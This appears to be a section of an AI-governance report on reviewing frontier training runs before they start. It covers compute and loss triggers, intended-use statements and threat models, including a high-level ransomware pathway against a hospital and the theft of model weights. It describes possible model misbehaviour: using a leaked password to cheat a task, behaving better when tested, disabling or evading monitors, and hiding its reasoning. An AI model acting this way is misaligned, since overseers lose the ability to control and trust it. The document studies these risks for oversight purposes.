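Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's losses, on its own test text, run from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. If regulators applied OpenAI's limit of 0.70, every Claude model ever made would be past it. This is partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text, divided the same way, and got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI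 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who suggests measuring loss per byte of text so that the division into tokens no longer matters. The problem looks solvable if companies also use a shared test set.

Gaming will be harder to prevent. According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that a developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by training on a somewhat different objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but to report a worse score on a broad set of tests, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie, and auditors could more easily catch the lie.

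Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic put four models through similar post-training and found less misaligned behaviour in the larger ones in an automated audit, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better when it noticed. On the other hand, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down.

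These objections are much stronger against a cap than against a trigger for review, because a misplaced cap stops a harmless model, while a misplaced trigger only adds some paperwork. A forecast that loss will fall well below that of any model the company has trained is a good reason to review a run closely, whatever its compute. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model's general capability, its ability to escape monitoring and its contribution to AI research.

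### Changes that need little compute

Some changes make a model more dangerous while adding almost nothing to its training compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way to decide which of a company's activities count as improving capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and they would rather include a harmless activity than miss one that speeds up progress. Both principles suit a pre-run review. But Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense for limiting a company's total compute but would be a mistake in such a review.

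| Change | Added training compute | What the developer should rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| New reinforcement-learning environments | Often small | Capability forecast, data plan |
| A new type of data | Can be under 1% | Data plan, threat model |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Small for the new model | Capability forecast, threat model |
| Access to new tools | None | Intended-use statement, threat model |
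| An architecture with less readable reasoning | Varies | Stopping conditions, monitoring plans |
| Use of the model for AI research | None | Intended-use statement, threat model |

The evidence for triggering a review is strongest for new training environments. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, yet their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.5. Environments can also make a model behave worse, as Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed ones showed. A batch of new tasks in a familiar subject needs only a light review if staff have already checked the scoring, but tasks that teach hacking or long unsupervised work need a full one.

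Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), usually to get much of a large model's ability into a smaller one. Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens of such outputs would take 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below 10^25, however much compute the teacher took. The teacher's abilities are therefore a better guide to whether the run needs a review than the student's compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, which also comes from published ideas, copied efficiency improvements and stolen secrets.

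Tools change what a model can do without changing its weights. A model that could only describe an attack on a network may be able to carry it out once it has a command line and an internet connection. Adding tools involves no training, so no training threshold applies, but the developer still needs to reopen the review.

An architecture that hides a model's reasoning deserves a review even if it doesn't make the model more capable. Many safeguards depend on staff or other models reading the chain of thought, and a design that does more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text would weaken all of them. Reasoning may already be getting harder to monitor in existing models. According to 机器之心, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning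 when asked to.

Using a model for AI research affects the models that come after it. Pachocki writes that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models, though OpenAI attributes its recent fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Kaplan supports a wait of some days before a company uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, to leave time for safety tests. Reviewers could decide before the training run whether to allow this use, since the plan for a run usually includes what the company hopes to do with the model.

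### Two hard cases

Suppose the example developer has finished its model, and a small team asks to give it another 5 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks that many agents must solve together. The stage would add 0.4% to the compute, and the team promises never to release the result. This stage should get a full review, though most companies would probably call it an experiment and let it proceed. The team is deliberately building a dangerous ability, and OpenAI did not plan to release the model behind the Hugging Face break-in either. One objection is that defenders need such experiments, and reviewing each one separately would slow them badly. Reviewers could address this by approving a whole series at once, with a compute ceiling and fixed conditions for isolation and monitoring.

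Suppose a company loses its licence to some of its training data and has to retrain an existing model without it. The new run takes 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above every general compute threshold in use, but it repeats the old design and methods on a subset of the old data. The company already knows roughly what the model can do and has safeguards in place for it. A short document should be enough. It should state what has changed and commit the company to compare checkpoints with the old model and to stop for a full review if the new one does better. The company will be tempted to add a year's worth of improved methods while the chips are booked. If it does, it is training a new frontier model and should go through the whole review.

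## Stating the purpose and intended use of the model

Once a run qualifies for review, the reviewers need to know what it is for. An intended-use statement should cover three things that people often treat as one:

- Research intent is what the team hopes to find out or achieve with the run.
- Intended use is who will do what with the finished model.
- Foreseeable use is what people will probably do with the model, whatever its developer wants.

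The company planning a model for software engineers may want to learn whether practice on week-long tasks lets a model maintain a large program almost alone. It intends customers' engineers to use the model on their own code. It can also foresee that some customers will use the model on other people's systems, and that its own researchers will use it to write training code for the next model.

A run can have a clear research intent and almost no intended use. OpenAI could have described the intended use of the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in as just "internal research", but to describe the research intent it would have had to mention persistence and collaboration between agents.

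*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. Good intentions therefore do not exempt a scientist. The policy counts an outcome as potential only if experts expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. AI reviewers could apply the same test to a model's foreseeable uses. Otherwise, a developer could fill pages with improbable misuses and obscure the few that matter.

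### Forms that developers already use

The practice of stating a model's purpose and intended use comes largely from model cards, short documents that describe a model for the people who might use it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). The "Intended Use" section of a card lists the model's primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses. The paper's examples include a model that recognises plants in the Pacific Northwest and a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens.

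A developer of such a model could fill in the fields precisely, but Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the uses as broadly as they like. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) adds potential misuse to the out-of-scope uses but still accepts "general-purpose tool" as a purpose. *Building Trust* (2024) objects that intended use covers who will use a model and for what, but not how. This gap matters more now that models act as agents. A statement of intended use would not distinguish an engineer who reads a suggested repair from one who lets the model change a live system overnight, because both are the same kind of user with the same task.

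Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is closer to a pre-run review, because teams need approvals before development begins. The team describes the system's purpose, its existing and planned features, the regions and languages it will serve, and each way they might deploy it. They then list the intended uses, including who will use the system, for what task and where. For each use, they record the benefits and harms to each affected group, and rate the complexity of the task and the role humans will play.

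Another part of the form has separate fields for:

- restricted uses, which the law or company policy limits
- unsupported uses, which the team did not design or test for, or which people should avoid
- known limitations
- the effects of failure
- the effects of misuse, whether intentional or not.

Microsoft designed the form for a product, and a team could complete it without stating which abilities they hope the model will not gain, or whether staff will use the model to build the next one. The form comes closest to covering alternatives in the question about fitness for purpose, where Microsoft reminds teams that a problem may have several valid solutions. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to document the tasks they intend a general-purpose model to perform.

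### What the statement should contain

A pre-run statement can use most of these fields, but it needs a few more because the reviewers are deciding whether the model should be trained at all. The table gives invented entries for the coding model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether practice on week-long tasks lets a model maintain a large program with one human check a day |
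| Capabilities sought | Finding and repairing faults across a million lines of code |
| Capabilities not sought | Breaking into live systems; hiding changes from human reviewers |
| Users and access route | Business customers, through the company's own servers; no release of the weights |
| Internal uses | Product code only; AI research needs a new review |
| Excluded uses | Any work on systems that the customer does not own |
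| Expected benefit | Customers repair known security flaws in two days instead of three weeks |
| Why a smaller or narrower model would not do | The previous model, after more training, repairs 45% of the test faults; customers need about 80% |

Stating which capabilities the company is not seeking is useful because reviewers can check them against the rest of the plan. If the company says it is not seeking the ability to break into live systems, but its training tasks include 500 hacking exercises, either the statement or the task list is wrong.

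The statement of purpose needs a separate line for internal uses, even if the model is meant for customers. OpenAI's models already contribute to the design of their successors, so a company that leaves this line blank has probably not considered how it will use the model internally.

Expected benefit is the easiest entry to exaggerate. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that research funders tend to ask applicants about public benefit and societal needs, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. An AI company asking its own board for a large budget is in much the same position. Stating the benefit as a figure that someone can check after release, such as the time customers take to repair a flaw, would at least discourage exaggeration.

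The last item may be the hardest to answer honestly. A company may want the most capable model it can afford and expect to find uses for it later. If so, it should write that down, because reviewers who know there is no specific benefit can give more weight to what the model might be able to do.

### Evidence from reviews of research proposals

Stanford University has tried something similar on AI research. Since 2020 its Ethics and Society Review has required researchers to complete a review before they receive certain grants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year. Researchers attached a statement to their proposal, usually about a page long, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explaining how the project's design would reduce them. At least two panellists from different fields read each proposal and scored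 their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals and asked some teams for a response, but the funder made the final decision.

The organisers added the requirement about design after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. AI developers will be tempted to do the same, so their statements should also link each serious foreseeable use to a decision about the training run.

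The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for responses from all six teams seeking large grants and 10 of the 35 seeking small ones, and it eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their design. Because so few people responded, the Stanford Ethics and Society Review gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

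The interviews were less favorable to the review than the survey was. Only four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, although one of these teams made privacy its main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Another researcher could not act on the panel's concerns about data collection because the team had already collected its data. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, so the survey probably makes the review look somewhat better than it is.

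One case resembles the problem AI reviewers will face. A team planned models to interpret overhead images of the Earth and promised to use them only for sustainability. It recognised that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panellists replied that naming a malicious use did nothing to prevent it, and that the team was assuming other data would be more attractive. They let the project through without requiring an answer. That leniency may have been reasonable for a small academic project, but it would be hard to defend for a frontier model.

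Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds these grants, later counted more than 160 reviewed proposals and over $67 million in research funding. The average is roughly $400,000 per proposal, so refusing one would cost far less than cancelling a frontier run. Stanford's experience is decent evidence that an early statement improves some projects, but not much evidence either way on whether reviewers would stop a dangerous one.

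AI conferences also review the ethics of papers and can refuse to publish them, but only after the researchers have done the work. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), the NeurIPS conference accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021, and the organisers of ICLR reported screening 190 flagged papers for 2023.

Biology reviewers in the United States have more power. Before applying for federal money, a lead scientist must state in writing whether the project is, or might become, "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The government will not fund such research. If a project only might become dangerous, the scientist and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits. A single national body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible.

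This body may also check up to 25% of the projects whose scientists declared no such risk. Scientists must tell the funding agency if their aims change. If the work may now pose the prohibited kind of danger, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. AI companies have an obvious reason to declare a run harmless, and random checks of those declarations would probably encourage honesty more than a longer form would.

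It is too early to know how well these rules work. The policy, dated 20 July 2026, replaced one from 2024. The National Institutes of Health kept projects it had already flagged on pause until it could set its own requirements (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy that day without mentioning any guidance. It noted that the government would need further legislation to stop dangerous research that receives no federal money. Scientists had mixed reactions to the policy, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), and even some supporters of tighter rules feared that its vague wording would cause confusion.

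### When a model has no bounded use

A grant proposal usually has a limited aim, but people may use a frontier model for tasks as different as writing code, checking a lease and planning a chemistry experiment. Its developer could truthfully say that the model is intended for any use the company's rules allow, but that would not help a reviewer. A longer list of uses would not help much more, because customers would soon find others.

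One solution is to list capabilities instead of uses. US biology policy has moved in a similar direction. The old rules relied mainly on lists of biological agents and types of experiment, while the new ones depend on the outcomes that research could produce, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, likewise define a pre-training risk assessment by the capabilities that the developer forecasts. Such a list can be fairly short, applies equally to customers and staff, and gives testers something to measure later.

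Useful and dangerous capabilities often come together. A model that can find security flaws to repair them can also find them to exploit them. A developer therefore cannot promise that a capability it does not seek will never appear, but it can promise not to train for that capability, to test for it, and to stop and investigate if it appears. A list of capabilities the developer does not seek will also miss those that nobody has thought of.

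The other solution is to write a narrow statement and bind the company to it through change control, a procedure for approving departures from an agreed plan, so that nobody has to predict every use in advance. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard v2* (2022) already has teams revise their assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. However, change control only restrains people who need approval, so it won't stop criminals from misusing the model. A company that has already paid for a model will also find it hard to refuse a profitable new use.

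Developers should probably use both the capability list, to address what outsiders might do, and change control, to address what the company itself does. How much each contributes depends on the model.

### A biology model

A company might want to train a model on genetic and protein sequences to design harmless viral shells that carry gene therapies into diseased cells. The intended users would be drug researchers, and the benefit could be large. A reviewer who saw only the intended uses would have little reason to worry.

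The list of capabilities would look different because the shells must avoid destruction by the immune system and enter particular tissues. Those abilities resemble two of the seven outcomes in the US policy, which are disrupting a beneficial immune response and changing which hosts or tissues an agent can infect. The reviewers would have good reason to ask whether the company could design useful shells with a narrower model that had learned less about dangerous human viruses.

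Change control would help only while the company kept the weights and gave customers access through its own servers, because it could then require a new review before admitting a different group of users. If the company planned to publish the weights, the list of intended users would be almost useless, and the reviewers should judge the run by the model's capabilities.

US policy would not require this review. The government exempts purely computational research from its ban unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. The rules apply later, when someone seeks federal money to make a dangerous agent that a model designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

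The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) came closer to a pre-run review. It encouraged institutions to assess models that could directly enable the design of dangerous pathogens, and to decide whether the research should go ahead. This was voluntary, but institutions would decide before the model existed, which is the right time when the developer may publish the weights. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have since proposed in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research (work that people could use for good or harm) should reflect the risks from AI.

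### A model for automating AI research

The problem of unbounded use still applies to a model trained mainly to automate AI research. Only the company's researchers will use the model, and for one purpose, but their work will produce other models with uses of their own. Microsoft's form has three questions to identify sensitive uses, covering a person's legal position or life opportunities, injury, and human rights, and a team training such a model could plausibly answer no to all three.

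A capability list is less informative here than it was for the biology model. The company wants the model to design experiments, write training code and work for days without supervision, and it would openly list these capabilities. The risk depends heavily on what the company lets the model do with them. Suggesting an experiment carries a very different risk from starting one on 10,000 chips, or from rewriting the tests used to evaluate the model's successor. The statement should therefore specify how much compute the model may use, which code it may change, and which of its actions need a person's approval.

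Change control suits these limits because every user is an employee and the company controls every permission. Suppose the approved statement lets the model propose experiments on up to 1,000 chips, with a researcher approving each one. Six months later, the team wants the model to start the experiments itself. The team should go back to the reviewers, even though the weights have not changed. It will be tempted to skip this step because asking takes time and outsiders are unlikely to notice. Giving the reviewers access to a record of what the model did and who approved it would make it much harder to change the model's use without telling them.

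The reviewers should also question the company about the expected benefits. Faster AI research benefits the company, but the benefit to everyone else depends partly on whether safety work speeds up as much as capabilities work. The company could state what share of the model's working time it will reserve for safety research, and the reviewers could check that figure against the same record.

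## Writing the threat model

An intended-use statement can list the misuses a company foresees, but a line such as "criminals might use the model to attack hospitals" gives reviewers little to check. A threat model expands that line into the sequence of events by which an actor would harm a victim. Reviewers can then ask which step the new model would make easier and what obstacles the actor would still face.

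### Building it step by step

For the hospital attack, the company planning the coding model could write down eight things:

1. Asset or victim: a regional hospital that cannot treat patients normally without its records system.
2. Actor and resources: five criminals with rented attack tools, about $100,000, and a week to spend on each target.
3. Pathway to harm: they get into a staff account, gain administrator rights, reach the backups, and encrypt everything before the security staff can shut them out. Then they demand a ransom.
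4. What stops them now: the two middle steps, because nobody in the group can find a way through an unfamiliar network.
5. Capability that would remove the obstacle: finding several flaws in a live network and combining them without expert guidance.
6. Safeguards: the company checks who its customers are and watches for signs of intrusion work, and some hospitals keep a backup offline.
7. Residual risk: the chance of success that remains after those safeguards.
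8. Observation that would show the threat model wrong: people with the group's skills do no better with the previous model than with ordinary hacking tools, or groups like this one turn out to be getting past the middle steps already.

The choice of victim affects the rest of the threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that Meta's earlier safety framework described an attack on a fully patched corporate network that followed best practice. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, describes an attack on a network with security typical of its kind. A hospital with old software fits only the newer description, and a much weaker model could help someone break into it.

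The criminals resemble one of two sample profiles in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). The taxonomy rates attackers on skill with AI systems, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, such as $50,000 to $1 million for money. The other profile is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and spends one to six months on the plan.

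A developer could call both actors "moderately capable", but they would want different things from a model. The researcher already knows the biology and needs help with planning, while the criminals need information about their target. Zhang suggests testing the researcher's case with planning tasks and participants who have advanced training, and testing the criminals' case with target research spread over several sessions.

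The threat model needs to describe the obstacle as carefully as the actor. NIST, the US standards agency, asks developers in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) to record how relevant the model's abilities are to each task in the chain, because a model may help with only some of them. If the criminals can already buy stolen passwords cheaply, a model that writes perfect phishing emails hardly helps them, and a company that measures this ability is testing a step that was never an obstacle.

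The last entry is the easiest to leave out. NIST comes closest to requiring it, by asking developers to compare past risk assessments with what happened after similar models came into use. If a company cannot name a finding that would change its mind, it probably hasn't been specific enough about the other seven entries.

### Putting numbers on the pathway

Suppose the company's experts give the group a 0.3 chance at each step, and expect the new model to raise the chance at the two middle steps to 0.6.

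| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into a staff account | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gain administrator rights | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reach the backups | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Encrypt everything before staff intervene | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole attack (the product) | 0.0081 | 0.0324 |

The model raises the group's chance of success fourfold, from about one attack in 123 to one in 31. This ratio is more reliable than either figure. If the true chance at each step were 0.2, the chance of success without the model would be 0.0016, and if it were 0.4, the chance of success would be 0.0256, which is 16 times as high. In either case, the model would still quadruple the chance of success as long as it doubled the chance at two steps.

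Next, suppose tests suggest that the company's safeguards would deny useful help to four groups in five, and that the blocked groups go ahead without the model. The average chance is then 0.8 × 0.0081 + 0.2 × 0.0324, or about 0.013. This residual risk is 1.6 times what it would be if the model did not exist. The estimate holds only if the company keeps control of the weights, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

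The comparison also depends on what "without the model" means. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes comparing a model either with a fixed historical standard or with whatever tools are available at the time. A fixed standard can hold back a careful company while its rivals proceed, but a moving one allows "risk creep". If rivals' models have already raised the criminals' chance from 0.0081 to 0.0324, a new model that lifts one more step from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the current risk but makes it eight times the original. The company should report both figures.

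#### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying works only if each figure is the chance of success for a group that has already completed the earlier steps. Experts who consider each step separately may instead give an average over all groups. Suppose that, without the model's help, half the groups are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.5, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The average at each step is still 0.3. But a skilled group completes all four steps with probability 0.0625 and an unskilled one with probability 0.0001, so the average for the whole attack is 0.0313, nearly four times the 0.0081 obtained by multiplying the step averages.

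If the model raises both kinds of group to a 0.6 chance of success at each of the middle steps, a skilled group's chance of completing an attack rises from 0.0625 to 0.09 and an unskilled group's from 0.0001 to 0.0036. The average rises only 1.5-fold, to 0.0468. Most of the additional successful attacks come from skilled groups, even though the unskilled groups' chances rise 36-fold. With eight unskilled groups for every skilled one, each kind would account for about half of the increase. This is a good reason to follow NIST's advice to consider how many malicious actors exist as well as what they can do.

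Dependence between steps can also reduce the risk. A model might get the group through the network quickly but in a way that alerts the security staff, which cuts the chance of success at the last step from 0.3 to 0.1. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.0108, only a third more than without the model.

#### When the actor can try again

A group that fails at one hospital can move on to another. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 33% without the model and 81% with it. The ratio between the two has fallen to about 2.4, but an 81% chance of success is more alarming than the original 0.0324 for a single attempt.

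Retrying individual steps changes the answer even more. If the group gets three independent tries at each step without starting again, a 0.3 chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657, and a 0.6 chance rises to 0.936. The attack then succeeds 19% of the time without the model and 38% with it. Zhang points out that patient actors can recover and learn from failed attempts, so the time entry in the actor's profile directly affects these results. Real tries are rarely independent, however, since a technique that fails because the hospital has fixed a flaw will fail again on the next try.

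In its first round of hacking tests, Meta gives a model ten tries at each exercise. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on 13% of tries will solve an exercise within ten tries about 75% of the time, the score at which Meta moves on to harder tests.

A model may also make attacks cheap enough for the group to attempt more of them. If 50 attempts a year became 150, the expected number of successes would rise twelvefold, from 0.4 to 4.9. The fourfold figure does not include the increase in attempts.

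These calculations are useful for finding which step matters most and which assumption the answer depends on. They are much less useful for estimating how likely an attack is. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of frontier AI risk remain mostly qualitative, and that the numbers developers give often come from experts rather than past records. Reviewers should ask the company for a range and for the reasoning behind each step.

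### What the company can learn before the run

The hospital attack is an example of misuse by outsiders. The company also needs threat models for theft or sabotage of the model and its training process, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. It can gather some evidence on all three before training, but the kind and quality of that evidence vary a lot.

#### Misuse by outsiders

Cyberattacks are the best-documented threat. Zhang cites the security firm Mandiant, which found that in 2025 intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. The company could use such figures to check its estimate for the last step of the hospital attack. It can also have an older model attempt the whole attack on a simulated network and compare the result with what people achieve using ordinary tools.

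Biological and chemical attacks are much rarer, and nobody can safely rehearse one from start to finish. Zhang reports that nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million in today's money on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. A model would have to replace a great deal of money and equipment before a typical plotter could do what the cult did, though a single programme is weak evidence of what such a weapon must cost.

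Experiments can fill part of the gap. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave some novices access to several frontier models and limited others to internet searches. The novices with models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks. This is good evidence that models help with the knowledge step, but weak evidence about producing or spreading a weapon. A developer can collect similar evidence from existing models before it trains a new one.

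A trial's relevance to a threat also depends on who took part. Meta distinguishes between small groups with low or moderate skill making known weapons, skilled groups making or improving high-impact weapons, and groups with extensive resources developing new biological agents. A trial with novices is mainly relevant to the first category. For the other two, a company would need specialists as participants, but NIST warns that specialists may be scarce and that governments may closely guard the relevant information.

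#### Theft and sabotage

When an attacker steals or alters a model, the developer is the first victim, followed by anyone the model later harms. The attacker's obstacle is usually the developer's own security, which exists before the model does. The developer can therefore hire people to attack its training cluster before the run and see how far they get.

NIST recommends such tests and an assessment of how skilled and motivated the likely thieves are. It also asks companies to consider insiders, including employees who work with outside attackers. It suggests limiting staff access to the weights and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. If a company plans to control misuse by keeping the model secret, NIST says the company should develop the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of unauthorised access. This recommendation is particularly suited to a pre-run review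 because it makes security a condition for starting.

A threat model for theft can be concrete. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes. If the company blocked outgoing transfers above 10 gigabytes a day, an insider would need about 80 days to copy the weights out. The reviewers could then ask whether anyone would notice within that time, whether the insider could compress the weights, and who can change the limit.

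The actor's resources also matter. RAND, a US research organisation, sorts thieves into five levels, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Zhang summarises the second level as a single competent professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. In its framework, which Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind argues that the low- and medium-resourced groups that would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable thieves. That seems right for those groups acting alone. But a skilled thief could sell or publish the weights, so the company should not assume that whoever steals a model will be the one who misuses it.

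Sabotage is harder to assess. Someone might change the training code, weaken the monitoring, or tamper with the data. The data plan has to address the last of these. Security tests can show whether an intruder could reach those systems, but not that nobody already has, and a careful saboteur would try to make the finished model behave normally in tests. Records of who changed what may be the only evidence the company gets, so it has to start keeping them before the run.

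#### Misbehaviour by the model

A criminal's motive is usually clear, but their ability is uncertain. With a model, the developer largely decides what resources it will have, including permissions, internet access and computing power, but doesn't know how it will tend to behave, because training hasn't shaped that yet.

The threat model should cover training, testing and internal deployment separately. During training, a coding model might get stuck on a week-long task and use a password left on a server to fetch the answer. During testing, it might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in deployment. Once employees start using it, it might alter the code that monitors it.

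Meta organises this family around two controls that could fail: assessment before deployment and monitoring in operation. Assessment could fail because new abilities emerge faster than staff can test them, or because a model's behaviour in tests does not predict its behaviour in use. Monitoring could fail because a model disables it, or because the model adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. These scenarios require different safeguards. Restricting what a model can change might stop it from disabling a monitor, but would do little about a model that has learned what the monitor detects.

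In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum called threats from autonomous behaviour entirely novel, with no historical precedents or established methods of assessment. The break-ins of 2026 have since provided some precedents. A developer can study how its older models behaved in similar tasks and train small ones on flawed tasks to see what they learn. But a good result is weaker evidence here than in the other families of threats, because a model may behave well in response to signs that it is being tested. This problem does not arise when studying a hospital network's defences, for example.

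Basing this part of the review on what the model will be able to reach is therefore safer than relying on a prediction that it will not try. One unexplained attempt by a model to get outside its permissions, found in the logs of a smaller run, would overturn that prediction.

### What the published methods offer

NIST's guidance suits a pre-run review because it calls for threat profiles before training. The developer predicts the new model's abilities from similar models already in use, lists the threats those abilities make plausible, and estimates the likelihood and impact of each. The developer also explains why it considers the list broad enough and how it will expand the list. One ability may need several entries. NIST gives the example of automated searches for software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state would use differently.

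The guidance is voluntary and has long been in draft. NIST published the first version in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, and says more than 70 experts commented on the first. Comments on the second closed on 15 March 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists it as still in consultation. A larger limitation is that the guidance covers only deliberate misuse, including misuse after theft. A company that followed it would still have no threat model for accidents or for a model that misbehaves unprompted.

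According to the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members' practices, some analysts start from a catastrophe and work back to how AI might enable it, while others start from a model's abilities and work forward to possible harms. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches, which is sensible because they miss different things. Analysts who start from abilities can end up with a list of what the model does well and little idea of which items would hurt anyone, while those who start from catastrophes may overlook an ability that has not yet featured in one.

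Meta starts with a catastrophe it wants to prevent, describes scenarios that could bring it about, identifies the abilities each scenario requires, and designs tests for those abilities. One cyber scenario, for example, is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in popular software that would take teams of human experts at least a month to find. In the corresponding test, the model must produce a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used code. This link between scenario and test is the method's great strength, because a reviewer can see what result would count as evidence of the ability.

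The Forum and Meta use similar filters to decide which harms deserve this treatment. Both look for harms that would be very large, that AI would make newly possible or much more likely, that have a credible cause, and that would be sudden or impossible to reverse. Meta requires all four, and its plausibility test is stricter because Meta must be able to define a scenario it can simulate. This keeps the work practical, but it can exclude a harm because nobody yet knows how to test for it, which is a poor reason to think the harm unlikely. Meta keeps a separate list of possible outcomes that need more research, and a pre-run review should include such a list.

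Zhang's profiles describe only the actor, and only for misuse threats. They are most valuable when a company plans to publish its model's weights, since it can't withdraw them if it has underestimated an attacker. They would also make companies' results easier to compare. Without them, two companies may both report a small increase in risk even though one assumed the attacker was a student and the other assumed a team of professionals. Zhang checked the scheme against a published list of conditions for a good taxonomy. A better test would be to give two teams the same attacker and see whether they chose the same levels.

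A company could combine these methods by taking the outcome and the tests from Meta's approach, describing the actor with Zhang's attributes, and comparing the result with existing tools as NIST recommends. It would still have to add its own account of theft and sabotage.

### How complete developers' threat models are

Most published threat models lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Researchers at SaferAI drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher did the initial scoring on most topics and another did it on governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. A criterion scored 0% if the framework did not mention it, 50% if the framework covered it in moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% if the coverage was exemplary.

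Risk modelling is the researchers' term for working out step by step how a risk could become a harm. Its score was based 40% on publishing a model for every type of risk, 40% on having a precise method, and 20% on having independent experts check the results.

| Developer | Risk modelling overall | Published models | Method | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | 50% | 39% | 25% |
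| xAI | 31% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 25% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| G42 | 15% | 10% | 2% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| Amazon | 11% | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| Cohere | 9% | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 5% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Magic | 4% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 4% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

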